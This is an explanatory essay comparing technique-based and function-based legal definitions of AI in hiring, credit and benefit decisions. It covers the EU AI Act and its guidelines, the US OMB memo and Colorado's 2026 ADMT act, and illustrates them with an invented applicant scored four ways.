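# Defining regulated AI by technique or by function in consequential decisions

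## How scores are computed and turned into decisions

Employers, lenders and public agencies often use scores to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit payment. Software computes the score from a job application, a credit history or a benefit claim, and a person with a low score may be refused. Lawmakers who want to regulate this practice must first decide whether a law should cover a system because of how it computes the score or because of what people use the score to decide.

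A technique-based definition covers a system because of how it computes its output or how it was built. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (quoted in Irish Council for Civil Liberties, *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, 2025). A function-based definition covers a system because of the decision its output feeds into, and Colorado's 2026 act is closer to this type. The decisions in question are consequential decisions, meaning decisions about a person's access to, or the terms of, something important such as work, credit, housing, insurance, education, health care or public benefits.

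Difficulty defining which systems to regulate has stalled attempts at oversight. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) describes a task force that the New York City Council created in 2017 to examine the city's automated decision systems. One city agency objected that the proposed definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had given up on deciding how the city should use such systems and was only trying to define which ones needed oversight.

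Spreadsheets can be used to reject job applicants, though the agency had a point, since auditing every spreadsheet that adds up a column would be excessive. O'Shaughnessy grants that a narrow definition is easier to enforce and comply with, but advises regulators to start with a broad one and narrow it only to make enforcement feasible or to target harms that particular complex algorithms cause.

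A law's scope is the set of systems and organisations it covers, and its duties are what those organisations must do, such as telling applicants about the scoring or testing it for bias. An organisation outside the scope has no duties under that law, however much harm its system does, and even one inside it may have to do very little. A lawmaker who thinks that language models need special checks can therefore write a law that covers only language models, or one that covers all scoring and adds an extra duty for scoring by language model.

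Schuett (2021) argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that policy makers should drop the term "AI" when defining the scope of regulation and instead name the main sources of the risks they care about. These sources could be technical approaches such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as physically interacting with the environment.

### One questionnaire, one applicant

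This example, including its numbers, is invented to make the techniques easier to compare. A retail chain gets more job applications than its managers can read. Every applicant fills in an online questionnaire, and software scores the answers and rejects anyone below a cut-off.

Real retailers have hired much like this for 25 years. *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) studied a US retailer whose 1,363 stores moved from paper to electronic application forms between June 1999 and June 2000. Applicants spent about 20 minutes on a 100-item personality test. A vendor's computers scored it and sent the store manager a percentile rank and a colour (red for the lowest quarter of scores, yellow for the next quarter and green for the top half). Managers were under strong pressure not to hire "red" applicants, and fewer than 1 percent of hires came from that group.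 Managers could still hire them, though, whereas the invented chain rejects applicants automatically.

Such tools are now common. In a survey cited by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), 70% of employers expected to increase their use of AI and automation in recruitment over five years. For *Humanless Resources?* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International tried two commercial platforms that give job applicants' CVs a numerical score.

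The retailer's personality test was a psychometric test, a standardised measure of a mental trait that nobody can observe directly, such as conscientiousness or verbal ability. The tester puts the same kind of questions (called items) to everyone, scores the answers by the same procedure and treats the result as evidence of the trait. The *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, a US professional body for educational measurement, defines a test as a procedure that takes a systematic sample of someone's behaviour, "scored using a standardized process". Under that definition, either a computer or a clerk with an answer key can do the scoring. Autor and Scarborough note that the retailer could have given the identical test on paper years earlier, and that the cost of running and scoring it may have deterred the firm.

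The applicant, Ruth, has worked in a shop for more than a year and is free on one weekend day. She rates her agreement with "I finish a job even when nobody checks", a typical psychometric item, at 3 out of 5. She has left two jobs within three months of starting them.

### Version A: points that managers chose

In version A, a few managers agree on how many points each answer is worth. A year or more of shop work adds 20 points, each free weekend day adds 10, and each point of agreement with the statement adds 5. Each job the applicant left within three months subtracts 10. Ruth gets 20 + 10 + 15 − 20 = 25. The managers set the cut-off at 30, so the software rejects her.

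This is rule-based scoring, in which people write the criteria, points and cut-off without fitting anything to data. The managers may be right about weekends and shop work, or they may be relying on a hunch.

Parts of the US government score applicants in a similar way. *Occupational Questionnaires*, guidance from the federal personnel office (OPM), describes giving a candidate 1 point for the lowest level of proficiency they can claim on a question and 5 for the highest, with subject matter experts advising on how much each area should count. USA Staffing's *Weight Based Rating Method* explains how the government's hiring software can calculate the points for each answer from weights for each question and competency. So a computer can produce the points on a card without learning from data about past employees.

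### Version B: points fitted to past hires, then fixed

Version B starts from records. The chain has the questionnaire answers of several thousand past hires and knows which of them were still in the job after three months. A computer looks for the weights that best connect the answers to the outcome. The standard method for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression. It multiplies each answer by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant, to get a number *z*. A formula then turns *z* into a probability:

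*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The probability is 50% when *z* is 0, higher when *z* is positive, and lower when it is negative. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the outcomes in the records as likely as possible. If fitting gives a constant of −1.0 and the weights in the table below, Ruth's *z* is −1.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8, which corresponds to a 31% chance of lasting three months.

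The chain then turns the weights into a simple points card using a method from *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017). The method rescales the weights so that the largest becomes 10, then rounds them to whole numbers. Here, the chain multiplies each weight by 10/0.7 before rounding.

| Question | Ruth's answer | Version A: chosen points | Version B: fitted weight | Version B: points on the card |
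|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year or more of shop work | yes | +20 | +0.6 | +9 |
| Free weekend days | 1 | +10 each | +0.4 each | +6 each |
| Agreement with the statement, 1 to 5 | 3 | +5 per point | +0.2 per point | +3 per point |
| Jobs left within three months | 2 | −10 each | −0.7 each | −10 each |
| Ruth's total | | 25 | −0.8 (with the constant) | 4 |
| Cut-off | | 30 | 0 (a 50% chance) | 15 |

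Ruth scores 9 + 6 + 9 − 20 = 4 points. A 50% chance corresponds to a little over 14 points, so the chain sets the cut-off at 15, and the software rejects her again. Nobody changes the card after that.

Jung and colleagues made their own card for judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A defendant aged 18 to 20 gets 8 points for age, and 6 more for one earlier failure to appear in court. With a release threshold of 10.5, a defendant with this total of 14 would have bail set. A 40-year-old with the same record scores 8 and would be released without bail. The researchers fitted the card only on defendants whom judges had released without bail, because court records can't show how the others would have behaved if released. The retail chain likewise doesn't know how the people it turned away would have done.

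Apart from the column of fitted weights, the two cards look alike. Each is a short list of points that a clerk could add up by hand. They differ only in how the numbers were set. Version B is a learned model, meaning a scoring formula whose weights or structure a computer fitted to data, and version A is not.

### Version C: boosted decision trees

Version C uses the same records but replaces the card with decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions about the applicant's answers, with a number at the end of each branch (a "leaf"). One small tree usually predicts poorly, so the software builds many and adds up their numbers. In boosting, it builds them one at a time and chooses each new tree to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, in the manual for the boosting program XGBoost, explains the arithmetic.

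Suppose the first tree splits people only by whether they have left two or more jobs within three months, and that 40 of the chain's past hires had, of whom 14 stayed. Before the first tree, the model gives everyone a 50% chance of staying, which would mean 20 stayers, so the leaf containing these 40 people is 6 short. The program divides this shortfall by the sum of a quantity that grows with the number of people in the leaf (here 40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10) and a constant, say 2, which stops small leaves from getting extreme values. The leaf's number, which applies to Ruth, is therefore −6/12 = −0.5.

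The second tree splits on shop work and then on weekend days, and it gives her +0.1. The third combines the statement with the abandoned jobs and gives her −0.3. Her total is −0.7. Google's *Decision Forests* describes the usual last step, which is to put the sum through a curve such as the logistic one above. Here that gives 33%. The chain again requires 50%, so it screens Ruth out. A working model could easily have hundreds of trees.

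Trees can give the same answer a different value for different people, which neither card can do. In the second tree, a second free weekend day would have raised Ruth's number from +0.1 to +0.4, but it might add nothing for somebody who has never worked in a shop. This flexibility can improve the predictions, but it also means that nobody can print version C as one list of points. Version C is still as fixed as a card, because the same answers always get the same score until the chain retrains it.

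The XGBoost manual describes random forests, another common method, as "really the same models" as boosted trees, with only the training being different. As with the two cards, looking at how the finished system computes would not be enough to tell how someone built it.

### Version D: a language model with a rubric

The first three versions work on ticks and numbers, while Version D scores sentences. The questionnaire now includes the prompt "Tell us about a time when a customer was upset. What did you do?" Ruth writes, "A man was shouting about a refund. I stayed calm and fetched my manager."

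A large language model (LLM) is a program that a developer has trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. In LLM scoring, the employer's software sends the model a prompt containing the applicant's answer and a rubric, a written list of criteria and what earns each mark, and the model sends back ratings. The chain's rubric has three criteria, each worth 0 to 2: the applicant describes a real situation, explains what they did, and shows that the customer's problem was solved. The model gives Ruth 2, 1 and 0. Her total of 3 is below the cut-off of 4, so the software rejects her a fourth time.

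Researchers use similar prompts. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a benchmark for LLM hiring evaluations, uses a prompt for rating an interview answer from 1 to 5 for "clarity, relevance, and depth". The prompt defines a 3 as meeting the requirements but needing a supervisor's guidance with new skills. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study of written job proposals, used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine criteria, and compared a small subset of the scores with a human reader's.

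In version D, people wrote the rubric, as they wrote the points in version A, but nobody wrote down why fetching the manager earns 1 mark and not 2. That mark comes from billions of weights that the developer fitted to general text, not to data on the chain's own hires. Older vocabulary also fits version D poorly. NCME's glossary defines automated scoring of written answers as scoring by computer "using a rules-based approach".

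The rating can also vary between runs, because the software that runs a language model often picks words partly at random. To allow for this, *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) averaged three ratings from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for each of 172,800 pairings of a freelancer with a project. One more mark on a second run would get Ruth through.

### From score to decision

Someone has to choose a cut-off before any of these scores can be used to reject an applicant. Managers chose 50% for versions B and C, just as they chose 30 points for version A. The 50% cut-off can't be derived from the chain's records, and if managers lowered it to 30%, Ruth would pass under both B and C.

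Some ways of choosing a cutoff are better than others. OPM's *What is an assessment passing score?* tells federal agencies to work with job experts and psychologists to determine the lowest level of proficiency at which someone can do the job. Applicants below the passing score are no longer considered. OPM distinguishes this from limiting the number of applicants to save time or money. The retailer in Autor and Scarborough's study set its cutoffs by rank instead, so "red" meant the lowest quarter of scores, regardless of the level of ability they represented.

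An employer using a language model can do without a visible cut-off by asking only for a shortlist-or-reject verdict, which leaves managers no number to adjust. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested this form of output for LLM résumé screening along with five others, including a numerical score, separate ratings for each qualification and a ranking of several candidates.

Unlike the real retailer, the invented chain also lets the software make the final decision. For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that many of those that automate recruitment are probably making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding can't be used to estimate how common this is among employers in general.

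## Definitions by technique: what it means to infer or learn

The main duties of the EU's AI Act apply to a scoring system only if it is an "AI system", which depends mostly on how it was built, and has a high-risk use, such as judging creditworthiness, screening job applicants or deciding who can get public benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take these conditions in that order and state that "not every software application or automated decision-making system" falls under the Act. A program that isn't an AI system therefore can't be high-risk under the Act, no matter how many job applicants it rejects.

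The duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same date for when organisations using such systems must start their required checks.

### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, defined AI with a list. An AI system was software that somebody had developed with at least one of the techniques in an annex, and that could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people. Oxford Law Blogs' *AI or More* reproduces the annex, which had three entries:

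- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules and facts collected from human specialists
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods

In that post, Raimond Dufour and three colleagues complained that the definition was broad enough to cover calculators and decision trees. The proposal already singled out risky uses, so they suggested dropping "AI" from the law and calling it the Technology Regulation.

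The European Central Bank (2021) pointed out that even "a scorecard using logistical regression" would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. It asked lawmakers to exempt credit scoring that relied only on regression or decision trees, provided that people supervised it and it had only a minor effect on the assessment of a person's creditworthiness.

The final Act has no annex of techniques. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is machine-based, works with some degree of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". From its input it "infers", in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives, how to produce outputs that can affect the physical or virtual world. The Act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.

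Much of this wording matches a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revised in 2023. The OECD's definition also requires a system to infer how to generate outputs, but it mentions autonomy and adaptiveness only in a separate sentence, as things that vary between AI systems. Insurance Europe's *Key messages in view of the ongoing trilogue discussions* had asked the EU to keep its definition close to the OECD's so that countries wouldn't classify the same system differently.

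Whether a scoring system is covered therefore depends heavily on what "infers" means. In Recital 12, one of the numbered explanations before the Act's articles, inferring can mean obtaining an output, which any program does. It can also mean deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", as a computer does when it fits the weights of a scoring formula.

Recital 12 names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that make inference possible. These were two of the three entries in the old annex, and the third, for statistics, was dropped. Credit scorecards that use logistic regression could still be covered, because logistic regression is also a standard machine-learning method, though dropping the statistics entry might suggest that lawmakers meant to exclude them.

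The same recital says that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This appears to exempt rule-based scoring, but the rules in an expert system also come from people.

### What the Commission puts inside and outside

The Act required the European Commission to explain the definition. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), whose final version dates from 29 July 2025, divides the definition into seven elements. Most of these exclude very little. A system has enough autonomy if it produces an output by itself from data that a person typed in, and the Commission gives expert systems as an example (paragraph 18). The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional (paragraph 23), so a formula that never changes after launch can still be an AI system.

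That leaves inference to separate AI from other software. The Commission reads "infers how" as referring to the building of a system (29), so the developer's techniques are crucial. The Commission sorts them as follows.

| Paragraphs | Kind of system | One of the Commission's examples | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32–38 | Machine learning | A spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes |
| 39 | Logic- and knowledge-based approaches | Early expert systems for medical diagnosis | Yes |
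| 42–45 | Systems for improving mathematical optimisation | A model that speeds up a weather simulation | No |
| 46–47 | Basic data processing | A database search for customers who bought a product last month | No |
| 48 | Classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding good-enough answers) | A chess program that judges positions by fixed rules | No |
| 49–51 | Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | No |

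Expert systems are the hardest of these to reconcile with recital 12. Typically, specialists supply facts and rules, and a program called an inference engine combines them. Suppose a benefits office enters two rules: people who live with a parent are dependants, and dependants under 25 can't get housing benefit. The engine can work out that a 22-year-old who lives with his mother can't get it, although nobody entered a rule about 22-year-olds or mothers. This is inference in the ordinary sense of the word, but people wrote both rules, and a programmer could get the same answer with two lines of conventional code.

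The European Commission offers no test for telling these apart, and some of its examples conflict. It lists sorting and matching among the operations by which expert systems "reason" (39), but excludes database software that sorts and filters (46). It counts search methods as an AI technique (39), but excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves (48). It calls early medical expert systems a prominent example of AI (39), but later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" (55).

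According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, the version that the Commission published in February 2025 seemed to exclude basic rules and cover complex ones, regardless of whether people had written all of them. The blog found no clear boundary between basic and advanced methods.

Paragraph 49 excludes systems that technically use machine learning if "a basic statistical learning rule" could achieve the same performance. The Commission's examples are mostly averages, such as always predicting the historical average of a share price, and few people would want to regulate those. Taken literally, however, the test makes regulation depend on how well a system predicts. A hiring tool that used a neural network would fall outside the Act if it did no better than an average.

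### The dispute over logistic regression

Paragraph 42 matters most for consequential decisions because it mentions logistic regression, a common way to build credit scores and the method that produced the weights in version B of the retail example. In it, the European Commission excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission accepts that such models can infer, but says that they don't go beyond basic data processing. It suggests that many years of use is one sign of this.

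Read literally, the sentence exempts programs that speed up regression and doesn't mention using regression to score people. The examples that follow are about weather and satellites. Logistic regression, like a neural network, is a statistical model that a computer fits by optimisation, and isn't really an optimisation method itself.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) published its objections the day after the February version appeared. It argued that paragraph 42 covers regression only as a tool for optimisation. Paragraph 45 distinguishes changes that make a system compute more efficiently from changes to its "decision making models". ICCL put regression that decides who gets public assistance in the second group, which would make it an AI system.

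ICCL also found a contradiction with recital 12, under which a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling". Any one of the three is enough, so a model that the Commission admits can infer should qualify. ICCL also rejected the Commission's other reasons, considering the age of a method irrelevant and calling the exclusion based on performance a strange excuse.

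The final version kept all the passages that ICCL had criticised. ICCL's reading fits the wording of paragraphs 42 to 45 better than a general exemption for regression does, but press reports suggest that the Commission intended a general exemption. Bertuzzi reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system* (2025) that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. When they came out, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system* (2025) that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression "as requested by the financial sectors, most notably banks".

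### What banks and insurers say about scorecards

The financial sector had been making this request for years. The European Banking Federation's *Understanding Credit Scoring* (January 2024), a joint statement with six other trade bodies, asked lawmakers to change a recital drafted by the European Parliament. Parliament had warned that simpler techniques such as decision trees "may also lead to legal gaps", particularly in combination with machine learning. The trade bodies wanted to add regression and expert systems to the list of simpler techniques, and to say that any of them mattered only in such combinations. Neither version appears in recital 12.

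The statement also cited the European Central Bank as saying that simple scoring models under human supervision "are not risky", but omitted that the bank had asked for an exemption only where the effect on the person's assessment was minor.

Later that year the Commission consulted on its guidelines. Its questionnaire, reproduced in the response from AFME, an association of large banks, singled out logistic regression as a method that had raised questions about scope. The IIF (2024), a global association of financial firms, replied that the definition should exclude statistical methods that firms had "safely used for decades".

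The European Banking Federation and its partners describe credit scoring by regression and decision trees as "rule-based". That describes how a scorecard is used but, as with the card in version B, not how its points were set. If a computer fitted the points to past borrowers' records, the rules were not defined "solely" by people, and recital 12's exclusion doesn't apply. The Association of German Banks concedes that regressions have "a very limited capacity to ‘learn’", but says that they contain no black box and so pose none of the risks that the Act addresses.

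The German Association of Actuaries makes the most detailed argument. Its paper *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) argues that generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, lack three features of an AI system: autonomy, adaptiveness and inference. The first two points conflict with the Commission's guidelines, which require very little autonomy and make adaptiveness optional. On inference, the association says that experts specify the whole equation, including its parameters. But the paper also describes the equation as "estimated", and its example has a column of estimates.

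That example does show why people find these models easy to defend. It predicts how often a driver will make a claim, using made-up numbers:

log(expected claims) = −3.50 − 0.025 × age + 0.000045 × annual mileage + 0.18 × regional class + 0.14 × vehicle class

Anyone can work out each factor's effect. For example, moving up one regional class multiplies expected claims by *e*^0.18, or about 1.2, whatever the driver's age or car. A neural network trained on the same data has no such list of effects to read off.

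The European Central Bank (2026) argues that a generalised linear model has a small and stable set of parameters, and that established statistical tools can show what each one does, whereas the Act's stricter rules are mainly for complex, non-linear or self-learning systems. It also argues that banks already answer to supervisors for their models, so further duties would cost them money without reducing the risk much. The German Association of Actuaries adds that insurers have less reason to choose a transparent model if it brings the same duties as an opaque one.

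These are reasonable arguments for lighter duties, though they focus on opacity. The European Central Bank itself noted in its 2021 opinion that high-risk systems would also have to meet standards for training data, accuracy and human oversight. A bank can fit a readable formula to records that leave out most of the people it will be scoring. Readability also has little to do with whether something is AI. In its 2026 opinion, the central bank asks the EU to take regression out of the high-risk category, whereas the actuaries want it excluded from the definition of AI.

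### An exclusion that courts can ignore

The European Commission's guidelines don't bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. In its announcement, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), the Commission said it would update the guidelines as practical experience and new questions required.

By April 2026 the financial sector feared that this was happening. In the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), banks and insurers wrote of "indications" that the EU's AI Office might extend the definition to common statistical methods. They also listed classical expert systems as not being AI, because they are sets of rules that always give the same result for the same case, but paragraph 39 of the guidelines includes expert systems in the definition.

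The same month, according to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026), the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, asked EU institutions to clarify that insurers' generalised linear models fall outside the Act. The AAE (2026), which represents European actuaries, backed EIOPA's proposal to add an exclusion for such models under human supervision to the amendments then under discussion. The Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL, complained that the Commission's proposal for those amendments left the definition unchanged.

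In July, AFME's *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) still asked for the exclusion and raised a new problem. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the Commission considers whether a calculator that works out a student's grade as a weighted average qualifies for an exemption from the high-risk rules. Only an AI system would need that exemption, and AFME objected that the calculator "infers nothing, learns nothing". If the Commission does regard a weighted average as AI, it will be hard to explain why a regression scorecard isn't.

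Some scorecards may avoid the high-risk duties even if a court decides that regression is AI, because the Act exempts older systems until their design changes significantly. As Data Protection Report notes, a system that stays the same could remain exempt indefinitely, unless a public authority uses it.

### The US federal definition

US federal agencies use a definition of AI that Congress wrote into section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for 2019. It has five overlapping descriptions. One covers systems that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. Another covers systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition or planning, and could easily include an expert system that diagnoses diseases.

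The White House budget office, OMB, narrowed this in memorandum M-25-21, its instructions to agencies on their own use of AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the memorandum replaced guidance from the previous administration. Under the memorandum, AI doesn't include robotic process automation (software that carries out routine clerical steps), other systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", or systems that learn only by repeating an observed practice exactly.

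OMB adds that no system is "too simple to qualify", whatever its model type, number of parameters or amount of training data. This is close to the opposite of the Commission's paragraph 49. The memorandum also borrows another statute's definition of "AI system", which covers "dynamic or static machine learning algorithms", so an agency can't argue that its model isn't AI because its weights are fixed.

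A logistic regression that an agency fitted to past cases would therefore count as AI, and an expert system consisting entirely of hand-written rules would not. If the banks are right about paragraph 42, the EU's guidelines exclude the regression and include the expert system.

As in the EU, the heavier duties apply to an AI system only if it also has certain uses. OMB calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on, for example, a person's access to education, housing, insurance, credit or employment. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, and give people a chance to appeal. An agency that refuses benefits using point values chosen by its staff has none of these duties under the memorandum.

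### The case for a line based on technique

The main attraction of a technique-based definition is legal certainty. Developers know how they built a program, but they may not know what each customer will do with it. If a law clearly names the techniques it covers, a developer can determine once, before selling the program, whether the law applies to it. The European Central Bank also wants banks to know in advance which techniques fall under the definition.

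The EU's definition hasn't provided this certainty so far. Data Protection Report advises companies to set aside obvious cases, such as word processors, and then check whether a tool's use could fall into a prohibited or high-risk category before considering whether the tool is an AI system. OMB's distinction is easier to apply, because a developer can usually say whether any part of a program came from data. But it counts a formula with two fitted weights as AI while excluding a program made up of a thousand hand-written rules.

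A technique-based definition can also help apply duties only to the systems they fit. For example, a requirement to check training data makes no sense for a program that has none. But that justifies limiting only that duty, not denying applicants notice of the scoring or a way to challenge it.

The other main argument for defining AI by technique is that it spares ordinary software. CAIDP Europe, a civil-society group, proposed a definition that leaves out the word "infers" and would cover machine-based systems that produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs. That definition could cover ordinary spreadsheets, as could the one put to New York's task force.

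Most people who use spreadsheets would have no high-risk duties under the Act, because their uses are not on its list of high-risk uses. The European Commission says that the "vast majority" of systems will have no duties under the Act even if they are AI systems. For the high-risk duties, the technique test matters only when somebody uses ordinary software for a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants with a spreadsheet.

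## Definitions by function: which decisions count

In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed an act on high-risk AI with a technique test: it covered only systems that infer. In 2026, before that act had taken effect, the legislature replaced it with one that has almost no technique test and covers nearly any computation that people use to decide about someone's job, home, loan or benefits.

### From "infers" to "uses computation"

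The 2024 act, SB 24-205, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs", wording very close to the EU's. Such a system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. An employer that used a points card to reject applicants would easily have met the condition about consequential decisions, but would still have had to work out whether adding up points counts as inferring, a term the act didn't explain.

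The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT). It defines ADMT as technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output", such as a score, ranking or classification, that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. The duties apply only to "covered ADMT", meaning ADMT that an organisation uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision.

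The act's basic definition requires a technology that uses computation, but otherwise doesn't depend on method. Software that adds up Ruth's points and a language model that rates her paragraph about the angry customer both use computation. A manager who adds up the same points with a pencil probably falls outside the act.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the Senate voted 34 to 1 for the bill and the House 57 to 6. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions organisations make from 1 January 2027.

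### The decisions on Colorado's list

The act covers decisions in seven areas:

- education enrolment and opportunities
- employment
- the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado
- financial and lending services
- insurance
- health-care services
- essential government services and public benefits

The 2024 act also covered legal services.

A decision in one of these areas counts if it relates to someone's access, eligibility, selection or pay. Prices and other terms count only if they are likely to seriously limit access. A lender that refuses Ruth a car loan has therefore made a consequential decision, but one that charges her slightly more interest may not have.

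Much of the act consists of exclusions, some of which depend on the effect of the decision. For example, routine scheduling is excluded only if it doesn't materially influence things like eligibility or pay, so software that cuts a shop worker's hours could still be covered.

The act also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology from the definition of a consequential decision, and this exclusion has no such condition. Yet a program that flags a benefit claim as suspicious can stop a payment just as effectively as one that checks eligibility, and the person waiting for the money may not know which one stopped it.

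The act also applies less fully in two of the seven areas, insurance and health care. Insurers subject to an existing Colorado law on algorithms and consumer data are treated as complying with the new act in their insurance business. Most of the act doesn't apply to organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, except when they make employment decisions. These organisations must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and make further disclosures if they use covered ADMT to decide who gets financial assistance.

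The act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, whereas California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply only to businesses above certain thresholds (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

A function-based definition requires lawmakers to choose which areas of life to cover, which kinds of decision to cover within each area, and which organisations to exempt because other laws already cover them well enough. These choices can be arbitrary, as they can be in a definition based on technique. But people can argue about whether legal services or fraud checks matter enough to regulate without first agreeing on what inference is.

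### The spreadsheet exclusion

Colorado's 2026 act still defines ADMT partly by technique. It excludes some everyday technologies from the definition, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers and certain spreadsheets. To be excluded, a spreadsheet must "require human analysis" and must not use machine learning, a large language model or a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks).

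The same exclusion also appears under "consequential decision", with "manual" added before "human analysis". This is an odd place for it, because a spreadsheet isn't a decision. The repetition may be a drafting accident, but it gives a business two provisions to rely on.

Suppose the retail chain keeps its applicants in a spreadsheet. The exclusion would work out roughly as follows.

| What the spreadsheet does | Must a person analyse it? | Machine learning or language model? | Excluded? |
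|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the managers' points for a manager who reads every application and decides | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adds up the managers' points, marks everyone below 30 "reject" and triggers the emails | No | No | No |
| Adds up points fitted to past hires for a manager who reads every application and decides | Yes | Arguable | Unclear |
| Collects a language model's ratings for a manager who reads every application and decides | Yes | Yes | No |

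A spreadsheet that isn't excluded is covered only if its output also materially influences the decision.

The second row shows that rule-based scoring isn't exempt just because it is simple or runs in a spreadsheet. If the formula rejects people without anyone reviewing the decision, the exclusion doesn't apply. This case matters most for people like Ruth, and Colorado's definition handles it better than a definition based on inference would.

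The first and last rows differ only in technique. In both, a manager sees a number, reads the application and makes the decision, and the number may sway the manager equally. Only the language model's rating, not the managers' points, can trigger duties to notify and explain, so whether an applicant has any rights under this otherwise functional law depends on a technique test.

The third row raises the European argument about logistic regression again. The chain could type the points from version B into a spreadsheet that only multiplies and adds. The spreadsheet would run no learning program, but its points came from one. The act defines neither "machine learning" nor "use", so it is unclear whether the spreadsheet "uses" machine learning. If a business with a fitted scorecard and a regulator disagreed about whether the business qualifies, either side could make a reasonable argument.

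The other condition is also vague. It's hard to call it analysis when a manager sorts a spreadsheet of applicants by total and interviews the top twenty. If sorting were enough, almost any ranked list in a spreadsheet would qualify. A sensible reading would require the person to work out something the spreadsheet hasn't already calculated, such as whether an applicant's experience suits the job.

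This exclusion also doesn't apply if the chain shows the managers' total in its recruitment software instead of a spreadsheet, even though the points and the manager are the same. The exclusions for calculators and databases are even less clear because they have no conditions. They presumably cover only the tools themselves, not a rejection program built on a database, but this isn't explicit in the text.

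The 2024 act excluded spreadsheets, calculators and databases from the high-risk category unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. It used a technique test in its main definition and a functional condition in its spreadsheet exclusion, and the 2026 act does nearly the reverse. The 2026 act could have kept the old condition and excluded ordinary spreadsheets without mentioning machine learning.

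### What Colorado gave up

The law firm Davis Polk (2026) calls the new act "decidedly narrower" than the old one. Its duties are narrower, but its central definition covers more kinds of computation.

The 2024 act would have required developers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact caused by the use of an AI system. Many deployers would also have needed a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments covering their system's risk of discrimination. The legislature dropped all three requirements.

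The remaining duties mostly concern information. For example, suppose the chain's software automatically rejects Ruth. Before using the software, the chain must notify applicants that it uses covered ADMT, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and tell her how to request more information. She can then correct factual errors and request a review by a trained person with the power to change the decision.

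If she left only one job within three months and the chain's records show two, she could use these rights to have the records corrected. But the act doesn't require the chain to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so she can't use the right to correction to contest the decision to subtract 10 points for each such job. The chain must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

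The act is weaker still against a card that disadvantages a whole group. Suppose the points for weekend availability screen out far more mothers than other applicants. Ruth may learn from her explanation that she lost points for weekends, but she can't see the pattern because she sees only her own result. An impact assessment might have found it, but the new act doesn't require the chain to look for it.

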